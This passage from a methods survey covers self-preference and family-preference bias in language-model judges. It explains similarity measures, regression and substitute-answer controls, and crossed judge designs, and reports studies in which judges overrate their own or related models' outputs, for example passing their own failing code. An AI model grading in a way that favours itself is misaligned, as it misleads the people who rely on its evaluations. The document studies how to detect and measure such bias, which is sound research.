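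In September 2026, Awuni and colleagues extended this test from a model's own text to text from other models in its family. As well as estimating family preference, they measured how well each judge predicted the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the rest. A typical token was therefore about twice as probable to the judge when it came from the judge's family (0.50 compared with 0.25).

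They then checked how much of the family preference was associated with predictability. In a regression that adjusted for quality, style and length, being from the judge's family was associated with odds of support about 1.35 times as high (a coefficient of 0.299). Adding predictability to the regression reduced this to about 1.12 times (a coefficient of 0.116), which was still statistically significant.

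Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% fall in the coefficient as the share of family preference that predictability causes. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can change the scale of the other coefficients. A common cause could also produce the same numbers. Suppose a developer trains two models to open every answer with a short summary. One of them, acting as judge, will find the other's summaries predictable because it writes them too, and it may rate them highly because its training rewarded them. Making the wording less predictable while keeping the summary might then leave the grade unchanged. Predictable text may also be better, for example because it is clearer. Testing whether predictability causes the preference would require changing how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed, which the study didn't do.

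Other results suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues had judges check code against tests whose results were known. Even among the quarter of outputs they found most predictable, judges were 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own code as in an unrelated model's. The judges showed no such bias on a test of following instructions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studies judges' bias between languages, reports a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log perplexity.

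### Likeness of style and content

Another approach is to compare the texts themselves, using embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a separate model calculates to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges gave more support to answers whose embeddings resembled their own family's style, and found no detectable relationship (p = 0.91). This doesn't rule out a preference for particular habits such as bullet points or cautious phrasing, because embeddings mostly capture broader features.

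Tieman and Markou propose a measure based on file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with shared patterns take up less space when the program compresses them together. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two texts and C(xy) is their size together, the distance is

[C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y).

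If two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,900 bytes together, their normalized compression distance is (1,900 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.75. The researchers then shuffled the characters and removed the part of the distance they could predict from the shuffled texts, leaving the part that depends on character order.

They measured these distances between 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with more distant writing shared fewer errors (partial correlation −0.216, adjusting for accuracy and embedding distance). Chance-corrected overlap in errors fell from 0.167 in the closest group of pairs to 0.086 in the most distant. Embedding distance alone showed almost no such decline. The method is appealing because it needs only text, but the relationship is modest, and they measured shared errors, not favourable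 grades.

Style may matter more than the choices a model makes about content. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested content choices without differences in wording. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences, and all ten then graded the sets on a 7-point scale. The models' selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made them 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. After adjustments for quality and severity, average self-preference was 0.003 points among the eight judges that used enough of the scale to tell sets apart. The researchers found large differences between judges, so some may still have favoured their own sets while others marked them down.

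### Whether the judge recognises its own text

Researchers can also ask a judge to identify text it wrote. Panickssery and colleagues tested judges with pairs of summaries and with one summary at a time, which was harder. With single summaries, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it rarely labeled a summary as its own, even when it was. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to label summaries as their own, even when they were not.

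Accuracy can be misleading when a judge tends to give the same answer regardless of the text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could recognize their own writing among texts from ten models. A judge that always answered "not mine" would be right 90% of the time, and most models did worse than that. When the models were asked which of the ten had written a text, their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. A fair score averages the judge's success rates on its own texts and on others' texts, so that always giving the same answer earns 50%.

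In some tasks, judges are more biased toward their own outputs when they recognise them. Pombal and colleagues split judges' own outputs by whether the judge recognised them. On code, judges were 1.88 times as likely to overlook failures in the outputs they recognised as in unrelated models' outputs. For the outputs they didn't recognise, the ratio was 0.72. On the instruction-following test, the two ratios were too close to distinguish (1.16 and 1.09).

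This doesn't necessarily mean that recognition causes the bias. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that models asked to identify their own answer chose the one they thought best. A judge that does this will appear to recognise the outputs it overrates. But a judge's beliefs about authorship can affect its grades. In the story experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled sets as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. The same sets scored about 0.4 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, regardless of who had made them.

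Recognition is narrower than the other measures because it concerns only the judge's own text. It can't measure how close the judge is to a related model or to a similar model from another developer.

### Choosing a measure when information is hidden

With commercial models, evaluators often can't see the weights, the training history or the probabilities. The best available measure depends on what is missing:

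| Missing information | Measure to use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training history | CAPA | Needs questions with known answers |
| Probabilities for answer options | CAPA, with probability 1 on the chosen option | Ignores how confident the models were |
| The judge's probabilities for a candidate's text | Predictability to an open model from the judge's family | The open model may differ from the judge |
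| Probabilities and an answer key | Compression distance | Only modestly related to shared errors |

For most evaluators, CAPA based on chosen options is the best place to start. It works through an ordinary interface, without access to weights, and can detect a resemblance between models from different developers. Family and developer are still worth recording alongside it, since doing so takes little effort and they may capture a shared style that multiple-choice answers miss.

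The questions used to measure similarity should resemble the work being graded, because two models that make the same mistakes in chemistry may write essays that have little in common. For short free-text answers with a known solution, Goel and colleagues suggest counting exact matches and setting the expected agreement to a₁a₂, the product of the two models' accuracies, because unrelated models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance. They offer no equivalent for essays, where the practical choices are predictability and compression distance.

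The precision of a CAPA estimate also depends on the number of questions. With 500 questions, the estimate for the stronger pair in the worked example has a 95% margin of error of a little under ±0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish it from the weaker pair's 0.53, but not to rank candidates whose values differ by a few hundredths.

Unlike CAPA, predictability gives a separate value for every answer, so an evaluator with access to the judge's probabilities can check whether the judge favours answers that are more predictable to it. But simple text is predictable to almost any model, so the evaluator should compare each answer's predictability to the judge with its predictability to other judges. If the models divide text into tokens differently, the comparison should use log-probability per character.

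## Separating favouritism from real quality with a reference score

Similarity measures can show that a judge and a candidate are alike, but not whether the judge grades the candidate higher because of it. The most direct way to find out is to compare the judge's grades with a reference score.

The simplest comparison, used in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), subtracts gold judgments, which are ratings from a more trustworthy source, from a judge's ratings of its own answers. If a judge picks its own answer in 65% of pairs and the gold judgment favours that answer in 55%, the difference is 10 percentage points. The subtraction is meant to keep real differences in answer quality from being counted as favouritism.

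Subtraction works less well when the judge is poor. A judge that votes at random picks its own answers half the time. If they deserve to win 30% of pairs, subtraction gives 20 points of self-preference, and if they deserve to win 70%, it gives minus 20, even though the judge favours nobody. The method in *Beyond the Surface* assumes that bias and differences in quality are only weakly related, which is false for a judge like this.

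### Choosing a reference

Program checks, such as unit tests, are the most objective reference, but they only work for tasks with checkable answers. Even then, a set of tests can miss a bug, and an exact-match text check can reject a correct answer in an unusual format.

These mistakes matter more when the candidate is strong. Pombal and colleagues graded programs with more than 5,600 tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and the much weaker Gemma 3 4B's failed 2,944. If the tests wrongly rejected 1% of correct results, those errors would account for about 54 of GPT-5's failures (16%) but only 1% of Gemma's. A judge that correctly passed those results would then seem to overrate GPT-5.

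Human ratings can be used for work that no program can check, such as essays and advice. But people disagree, and they may share tastes that have little to do with quality. If human raters prefer short answers and a judge model scores long ones higher, the judge will appear to favour every model that writes long answers, perhaps including itself.

A panel of unrelated models is cheaper. Roytburg and colleagues graded open-ended answers by a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each pair of these models agreed fairly well (0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But models can also agree on wrong verdicts. On LiveCodeBench tests that every candidate had failed, Pombal and colleagues found that five judges from different families still agreed more than they would by chance (0.15 on a similar scale). The correct verdict was always "fail", so the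 extra agreement came from judges passing the same faulty programs. Chen and colleagues checked their gold judgments against human ones, a sensible precaution with any panel.

If none of these references is good enough, an evaluator can still look for favouritism by comparing how different judges grade the same candidates.

### Adjusting for quality with a regression

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, replace the subtraction with a regression. It predicts the score that judge *j* gives an answer:

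score = α + δ_j + β_j S + γ_j O + λ_F R + η_d + ε.

S is the reference score. O is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, while R is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. The coefficients mean the following:

- α is a starting level common to all scores.
- δ_j is the judge's general leniency, the opposite of severity.
- β_j is how much the judge's score rises when the reference score rises by one point.
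- γ_j is self-preference, the extra credit for the judge's own answers at a given reference score.
- λ_F is family preference, which the researchers estimate once for each family.
- η_d allows for criteria on which judges score higher or lower than the reference does.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If an unrelated answer has a reference score of 0.5, the judge gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and gives an equally good answer of its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The regression also works for the judge that votes at random. That judge's β is zero, so the regression predicts the same score for every answer, and γ is also about zero.

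The researchers collected 596 prompts, which were either questions or requests for summaries of news articles. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered each prompt, producing 5,364 answers. The same nine models graded all the answers on six criteria, including completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people also graded every answer on each criterion, and the average of their grades was the reference score.

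GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, with 90% confidence intervals entirely above zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate was also positive. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B's interval was entirely below zero. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. With nine judges and 90% intervals, we would expect about one interval to exclude zero by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all the self-preference results.

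Self-preference was small, at around 0.02, and most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a difference this small could still affect a comparison between models as close as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

Self-preference also varied by criterion and type of task. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was largest on factual correctness, and for most judges it was larger on open-ended questions than on summaries. Llama 3 8B's negative self-preference was strongest on faithfulness, which is whether an answer sticks to the material in the prompt. An average over all criteria can therefore hide which criteria a judge's bias affects most.

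### How noise in the reference can look like bias

Agreement among the human raters in this study was low, averaging 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha reached 0.47 for completeness and helpfulness, but was only about 0.15 for conciseness, logical structure and faithfulness. It may make the ratings look worse than they were, because nearly all the answers got high marks, which makes chance agreement common. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. However, when a more experienced team graded 210 of the answers, the correlation between the two teams' scores averaged only 0.33.

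Noisy reference ratings make β too small, because random errors in those ratings don't affect the judge's score. The regression then gives too little weight to real differences in quality, and some of those differences end up in γ.

Suppose a perfectly fair judge scores every answer at its true quality, and its own answers are 0.04 better than other models' on average. With a perfect reference, β would be 1 and γ would be 0. Now treat the alpha of 0.28 as the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of variation in that rater's scores that reflects real quality. The standard Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of an average of three raters at

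(3 × 0.28) / (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54.

This lowers β to about 0.54. The regression attributes 0.54 × 0.04, or 0.022, of the judge's advantage to quality. The remaining 0.018 looks like self-preference and is about as large as the effect in the study. If the judge's answers were 0.04 worse than the others, γ would be −0.018.

Noise alone could therefore make strong models seem to favour themselves and weak models seem to mark themselves down, which is roughly what Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. They acknowledge that variation between raters can inflate their estimates. But three of their results are hard to explain by noise alone:

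- The estimates were similar when they replaced the human ratings with average grades from models outside the judge's family.
- Llama 3 8B marked itself down most on faithfulness, where human raters saw little difference between the models.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were weaker models.

Some of the bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain. An evaluator who knows the reference's reliability can correct for noise by dividing β by that reliability before calculating γ. In the example, this restores β to 1 and γ to 0. More raters per answer would also help. With an alpha of 0.28, it would take about ten raters to reach a reliability of 0.8.

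Spiliopoulou and colleagues also assume that, apart from favouritism, the judge and the raters have the same preferences. They tested this for length by adding length to the regression, and their estimates barely changed. A difference in preferences over tone or layout could still be mistaken for self-preference.

### When self-preference is justified

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* separates *legitimate self-preference*, where the judge picks its own answer and is right, from *harmful self-preference*, where it picks its own answer although the other is better. The study used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The study measured both kinds of self-preference only on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

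Most of the strong judges' preference for their own answers was legitimate. On mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in these pairs, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

Both figures can be high because strong models are rarely wrong. For example, a judge might compare its own answers with another model's in 100 pairs, each with one correct answer. Its own answer is correct in 95 pairs, and it votes for itself in 90 of those and in 4 of the other 5. Then 96% of its 94 votes for itself are legitimate, but it also votes for itself in 80% of the pairs it should lose.

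Averages can hide this kind of bias. Roytburg and colleagues break the simple subtraction into two parts:

bias = (1 − A)H − A(1 − L).

A is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer deserves to win. H is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer should lose, and L is how often it does so when that answer should win. The overall bias is the share of pairs the judge wrongly awards to its own answer, (1 − A)H, minus the share it wrongly awards to the other answer, A(1 − L). If A is 0.90, H is 0.80 and L is 0.91, these shares are 0.080 and 0.081, so the bias is almost zero. A report of "no overall bias" would be accurate, but it would omit that the judge votes for its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer should lose.

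The 86% figure for Qwen2.5-72B is less precise than it looks, because the judge made few mistakes. The figure is an unweighted average over seven opponents. The rate was 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the experiment, they had only 20 wrong answers from this judge.

The study also found that models that were better at a task tended to be better at judging it (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90), which supports using strong models as judges. But the finding doesn't cover the many real comparisons in which both answers are acceptable and the judge has to choose on style or usefulness. In those cases, a judge could pick its own answer every time without affecting either measure.

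### Counting unearned passes

Pombal and colleagues apply the idea of harmful self-preference to rubrics. They count how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the output fails it, which we can call an *unearned pass*. For one judge and one candidate,

unearned pass rate = failed criteria that the judge passes / all criteria that the candidate fails.

A lenient judge will have a high rate for everyone, so they divide its rate on its own output by its average rate on models from other families:

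self-preference ratio = rate on own output / average rate on unrelated models' output.

A ratio of 1 means that the judge passes its own failures as often as those of unrelated models. If it passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of theirs, the ratio is 1.5. For family preference, the numerator is the average rate at which the judge passes its relatives' failures.

They tested 12 judges on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. On LiveCodeBench, each unit test served as a criterion. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, many of them subjective, so the reference there was a majority vote of five models. Here are the ratios for six of the judges, with 95% intervals:

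| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
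| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |

Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1 on IFEval, but the researchers could rule out chance for only two. GPT-5's interval on IFEval was wide because it had only 32 failures, 7 of which it passed as a judge. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges had intervals entirely above 1. Clear criteria therefore don't prevent self-preference, even when a program could check them.

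A ratio below 1 means that a judge is harder on its own failures than on other models'. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of unrelated models'. Its answers were among the weakest, which might have made its failures easier to spot, but its ratio was still 0.71 when the researchers compared it only with models of similar quality. With the same restriction, some other judges' ratios crossed 1. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13, and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. Ratios this close to 1 depend heavily on which candidates are in the comparison.

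The HealthBench ratios also depend on the panel, which included a model from every judge's family and so may have shared some of the judges' mistakes. GPT-oss-120B was on the panel, and its ratio was 1.00. When its family was left out of the reference, its ratio rose to 1.26, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

These differences can affect final scores. After an adjustment for general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than the panel did on HealthBench's 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, but the estimates for individual topics were imprecise.

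### Why GPT-5's ratio of 20 is hard to interpret

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38%. It passed an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, and dividing by this small number gives a ratio of about 20. If it had passed 5% of the unrelated models' failures, the ratio would have been 7.6, even with the same leniency towards its own code.

A judge that passes most of the failures from unrelated models can't get a ratio this high. Llama 4 Maverick passed 58% of those failures and 78% of its own, and its ratio would have been only 1.7 even if it had passed all of its own. The difference between the two rates, which is 36 percentage points for GPT-5 and 20 for Maverick, gives a more balanced comparison. Evaluators should report both rates alongside any ratio.

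GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than a weaker model's, since a strong model's program might fail only in a rare case rather than crash on every input. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one strong candidate at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used 209 to 247 tests.

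The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. The researchers counted each failed test as independent evidence, but each problem has about 32 tests, and a program based on a misreading of the problem can fail them all. GPT-5's 337 failures could come from little more than ten programs, so a few misread problems could account for much of the result.

GPT-5 seems to overrate its own faulty code, since the ratio stayed well above 1 in the fairer comparisons. But the size and cause of the bias are unclear. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing the program, it may misread it again when grading, and would then pass the faulty program whoever wrote it.

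### Comparing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this problem. They start with a question that the judge got wrong and another model got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer. They then replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, and have the judge vote again. The measure of self-preference is

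excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for substitute wrong answer),

averaged over all such questions. A judge that can't solve the problem and votes at random will choose its own wrong answer 50% of the time. It will choose the substitute equally often, so its excess is zero.

They reproduced four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported. About half of the results (51%) stayed statistically significant. A few examples show how much judges differed:

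| Judge and task | Votes for own wrong answer | Excess over substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

The reduction in apparent bias averaged 89.6%, but it varied widely between judges. Gemma 2 9B kept over half of its apparent bias, while some judges had a negative excess, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and raises the average. Evaluators should therefore test the particular judge they use and be more suspicious of large models, which tended to keep more of their self-preference.

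The control also casts doubt on whether having judges reason before the verdict reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that Qwen2.5-7B's harmful self-preference on mathematics fell from 57% to 19% when the model wrote out its reasoning first. When Roytburg and colleagues tested the same judge, its excess self-preference was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 without. Their results for other judges and tasks were mixed. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in self-preference on IFEval when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

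### Can the control remove real bias?

The control measures how much more often a judge votes for its own answers than for the substitutes. If the substitutes come from similar models, the control may subtract similarity bias along with the judge's uncertainty. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time, for a similar model's 48% and for an unrelated model's 40%. The measured excess is 10 points if the substitutes come from the unrelated model, but 2 points if they come from the similar one.

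Roytburg and colleagues accept a model as a substitute only if it got the same question wrong as the judge. Models that often fail on the same questions as the judge will therefore supply more of the substitutes, which makes the substitutes more likely to be similar to the judge.

The researchers checked for family preference by leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family and report that the results barely changed. This suggests that family preference had little effect on the results, but it doesn't rule out other similarity bias, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes.

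A stricter check used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge. This cancels out any credit the judge gives for the mistake itself, so any remaining excess must come from something else, such as the wording or the reasoning. On mathematics, programming and factual questions combined, three of the 11 judges still had a clear excess: 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. The other eight were at or below zero. A shared mistake therefore can't explain all the self-preference of the largest judges.

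In another check, the researchers used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The excess fell to 2.1 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, both within the margin of error. Only Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.9 points, still had an excess more than twice its standard error. The data can't distinguish between two explanations for the drop. The original substitutes may have been too weak, which made the judge's own answers look favoured. But models of similar accuracy also tend to make similar mistakes, so the stricter comparison may have removed some real similarity bias.

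Substitutes can also be better than the judge's own output. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged news summaries, their excess was between −18 and −23 points. A summary isn't simply right or wrong, and the control requires only that the judge's summary and the substitute both be worse than a third one. If the substitutes were usually better than the judge's own summaries, even a fair judge would prefer them and have a negative excess.

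To measure similarity bias as a whole, an evaluator could run the control twice, first with substitutes that have a high CAPA with the judge and then with substitutes that have a low one. If the judge voted for similar models' wrong answers 48% of the time and for dissimilar models' wrong answers 40% of the time, the 8-point gap would be evidence of similarity bias, provided the two groups of answers were equally convincing. Human raters or unrelated judges could check that.

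### What each method assumes

The regression is the best choice for open-ended work with several human ratings per answer, provided the evaluator corrects for noise. For tasks with checkable answers, the substitute control separates favouritism from uncertainty better than the ratio does, but it needs several candidates that fail on the same questions.

| Method | Used by | Main assumptions | If they are false |
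|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating minus reference | Chen and colleagues | The judge can recognise quality and grades on the same scale as the reference | A random judge seems to favour its own answers if they are weak and mark them down if they are strong |
| Regression on the reference score | Spiliopoulou and colleagues | The reference has little noise, and the judge and raters share the same tastes | Judges that write better answers seem to favour themselves |
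| Ratio of unearned passes | Pombal and colleagues | The checks are correct, and all candidates' failures are equally easy to spot | Strong models with subtle failures get inflated ratios |
| Substitute wrong answers | Roytburg and colleagues | The substitutes are as convincing as the judge's answer but don't resemble it | Similar substitutes hide similarity bias, and weak ones exaggerate self-preference |

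## Detecting favouritism without a reference score by crossing judges and candidates

When no reference score is available, an evaluator can compare the judges with each other. If the Qwen judge scores Qwen's answers higher than the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges do, the quality of the answers can't explain the gap, because all four judges graded the same text.

### Laying out the experiment

In a crossed design, every judge grades every candidate on the same prompts. Awuni and colleagues started with 200 prompts from three public benchmarks and dropped six because at least one answer was too short or too poor. Four judges, one from each family, compared all six pairs of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). No judge graded its own answers, so the design measures family preference.

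Judging each pair of answers in both orders separates a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes each verdict from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's preference for a candidate and b is its preference for whichever answer comes first, the verdict is q + b when the candidate comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Half the difference between the two verdicts is therefore q, and half their sum is b. For example, if a judge returns +2 and then 0 after the swap, q and b are both 1.

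Skipping the swap is risky because the order of the answers can affect which one wins. Anand (2026) found in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage doesn't cancel out because it differed between systems, reaching 25 points for one of them. Only 15.9% of the papers Anand audited controlled for order.

The evaluator should also hide the candidates' names, since names alone can change grades. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, removes model names from the answers and withholds the cost per token, which could identify the vendor. But hiding names removes little of the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked their own answers 1.24 positions too high with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

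The number of prompts needed depends on how small a bias the evaluator wants to detect. The medical study calculated that about 114 observations give a 90% chance of detecting a judge that picks its own answer 65% of the time when 50% would be fair. For a judge that does so 55% of the time, the same calculation gives about 1,050.

More prompts make the estimate of these particular judges' favouritism more precise, but they help less with deciding which candidate is better. Anand estimates that, with one judge, the smallest detectable difference in win rate falls from 19.1 points with 30 prompts to 10.1 with 500, and then only to 9.8 with 805. Adding a second judge to the 805 prompts lowers it to 7.1, because part of the error comes from each judge's leaning towards particular candidates.

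Margins of error should treat each prompt as one independent observation. In the Awuni study, each prompt produced 48 judgments of the same few answers, so those judgments aren't independent. To get an interval, the evaluator draws 194 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all 48 judgments for each, and recalculates the result. The evaluator repeats this 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

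Treating related judgments as independent makes results look too certain. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks models by their research proposals, got intervals 11 to 27% wider when it resampled whole contexts instead of single pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that up to 28% of its comparisons were significant only if it counted every judge's vote as independent.

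### Comparing judges on the same candidate

The results form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate. In the Awuni study, a candidate scores 1 for a pair if the judge picks it in both orders, 0 if the judge picks the other answer in both, and 0.5 if the pick changes with the order. Each cell contains the average, called the candidate's *support*. It has four parts:

support = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc.

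- μ is the overall mean.
- a_j is the judge effect, or how generous judge j is to everyone.
- b_c is the candidate effect, or how well candidate c does with the average judge.
- γ_jc is the interaction term, the support that belongs to this judge and this candidate together.

The b values add up to zero, as do the γ values in every row and column. In pairwise grading, μ is 0.5 and a_j is zero, because a judge can't be generous to both answers in a pair.

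The obvious way to look for favouritism is along a row, comparing the judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. But candidates differ in quality, so b_c doesn't cancel. With four families, the other three have an average b of −b_f/3, where f is the judge's own family, so

row comparison = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff).

Going down a column instead keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge. The same b_f is in every cell and drops out:

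column comparison = (4/3)γ_ff.

For Qwen, b is 0.063 and γ is 0.057, so its own judge's support for it is 0.5 + 0.063 + 0.057 = 0.620. The row comparison is 0.160, more than half of which comes from Qwen's strength as a candidate. The column comparison is 0.076. Yi has the same γ but a b of −0.060, so its weakness almost exactly cancels the lift from its own judge, and the row comparison is −0.004.

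| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Column comparison (95% interval) | Row comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 (0.056–0.111) | about 0.06 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 (0.050–0.102) | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 (0.050–0.103) | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 (0.007–0.060) | about 0.06 |

The average lift across the four families was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Rows and columns give the same average because the b values cancel. The error arises only when an evaluator uses a row to estimate a particular judge's bias.

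Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human judgment. Two people labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers, and agreed on 266. Of these, 248 had usable verdicts from all four judges. Adding the human label to a regression on those 248 pairs barely changed the coefficient for being from the judge's family (0.370 before, 0.382 after). So quality differences that people could see don't explain the lift, although the two labellers' agreement was only moderate (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

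The lift was positive in all 72 ways of running the analysis, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced it from 6.7 points to 3.7. The models are also old and fairly small. They date from 2024, the largest has 72 billion parameters, and the main experiment ran them in compressed form. The 6.7-point figure shouldn't be used to correct a current judge's grades.

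### What else can produce a lift

In pairwise grading, a judge that raises one candidate's score must lower the scores of others. Suppose four candidates are equally good. Three judges each give their own family 0.56, which leaves 0.48 for each of the rest, while the fourth judge is fair and gives every candidate 0.50. The fair judge's family then gets 0.50 from its own judge and 0.48 from the others, a lift of 2 points without any favouritism by that judge. Some of Llama's 3.4 points may come from this effect.

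A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can also appear to favour a weak relative. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded each other and themselves from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five nearly the same grade, between 7.87 and 8.02, and so tied for first place by its own grades. The other judges gave it an average of 6.91 and gave the remaining candidates an average of 8.62. Zhu and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with self-preference, but a judge that gave every model an 8 regardless of quality would produce it too.

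The Yi result has the same weakness. Yi's own judge gave it 0.497, almost exactly what a judge choosing at random would give, while the others gave it 0.421. Gemma's lift is harder to dismiss, because its own judge gave Gemma, a slightly below-average candidate, 0.543. An evaluator can test whether a judge is merely undiscriminating by comparing how clearly it and the other judges separate the candidates it isn't related to.

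### Grades on a scale

On a rating scale, judges differ in severity, so a_j is no longer zero and the column comparison needs another step. *K-Bench* subtracts one gap from another:

(judge's grade for itself − its average grade for others) − (other judges' grade for it − their average grade for others).

GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 out of 10 and the other eight models an average of 5.05, a gap of 2.85. The other two judges gave Sol 8.11 and the rest 6.09, a gap of 2.02. Sol's gap was therefore 0.83 points larger than theirs. Comparing only the scores for Sol would have suggested that it underrated itself by 0.2 points, because it scored all the models lower than the other judges did, but itself by a smaller margin. Grok 4.5's gap exceeded that of its fellow judges by 0.11 points.

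Sol's bias as a judge put it first in the pooled ranking by 0.42 points, even though both other judges ranked Claude Opus 5 above it. Sol gave Claude Opus 5 a grade of 6.40, while the other two gave it 8.15 and 8.29. With only two other judges, it is hard to tell how much of that bias is favouritism and how much is an unusual view of good scientific work.

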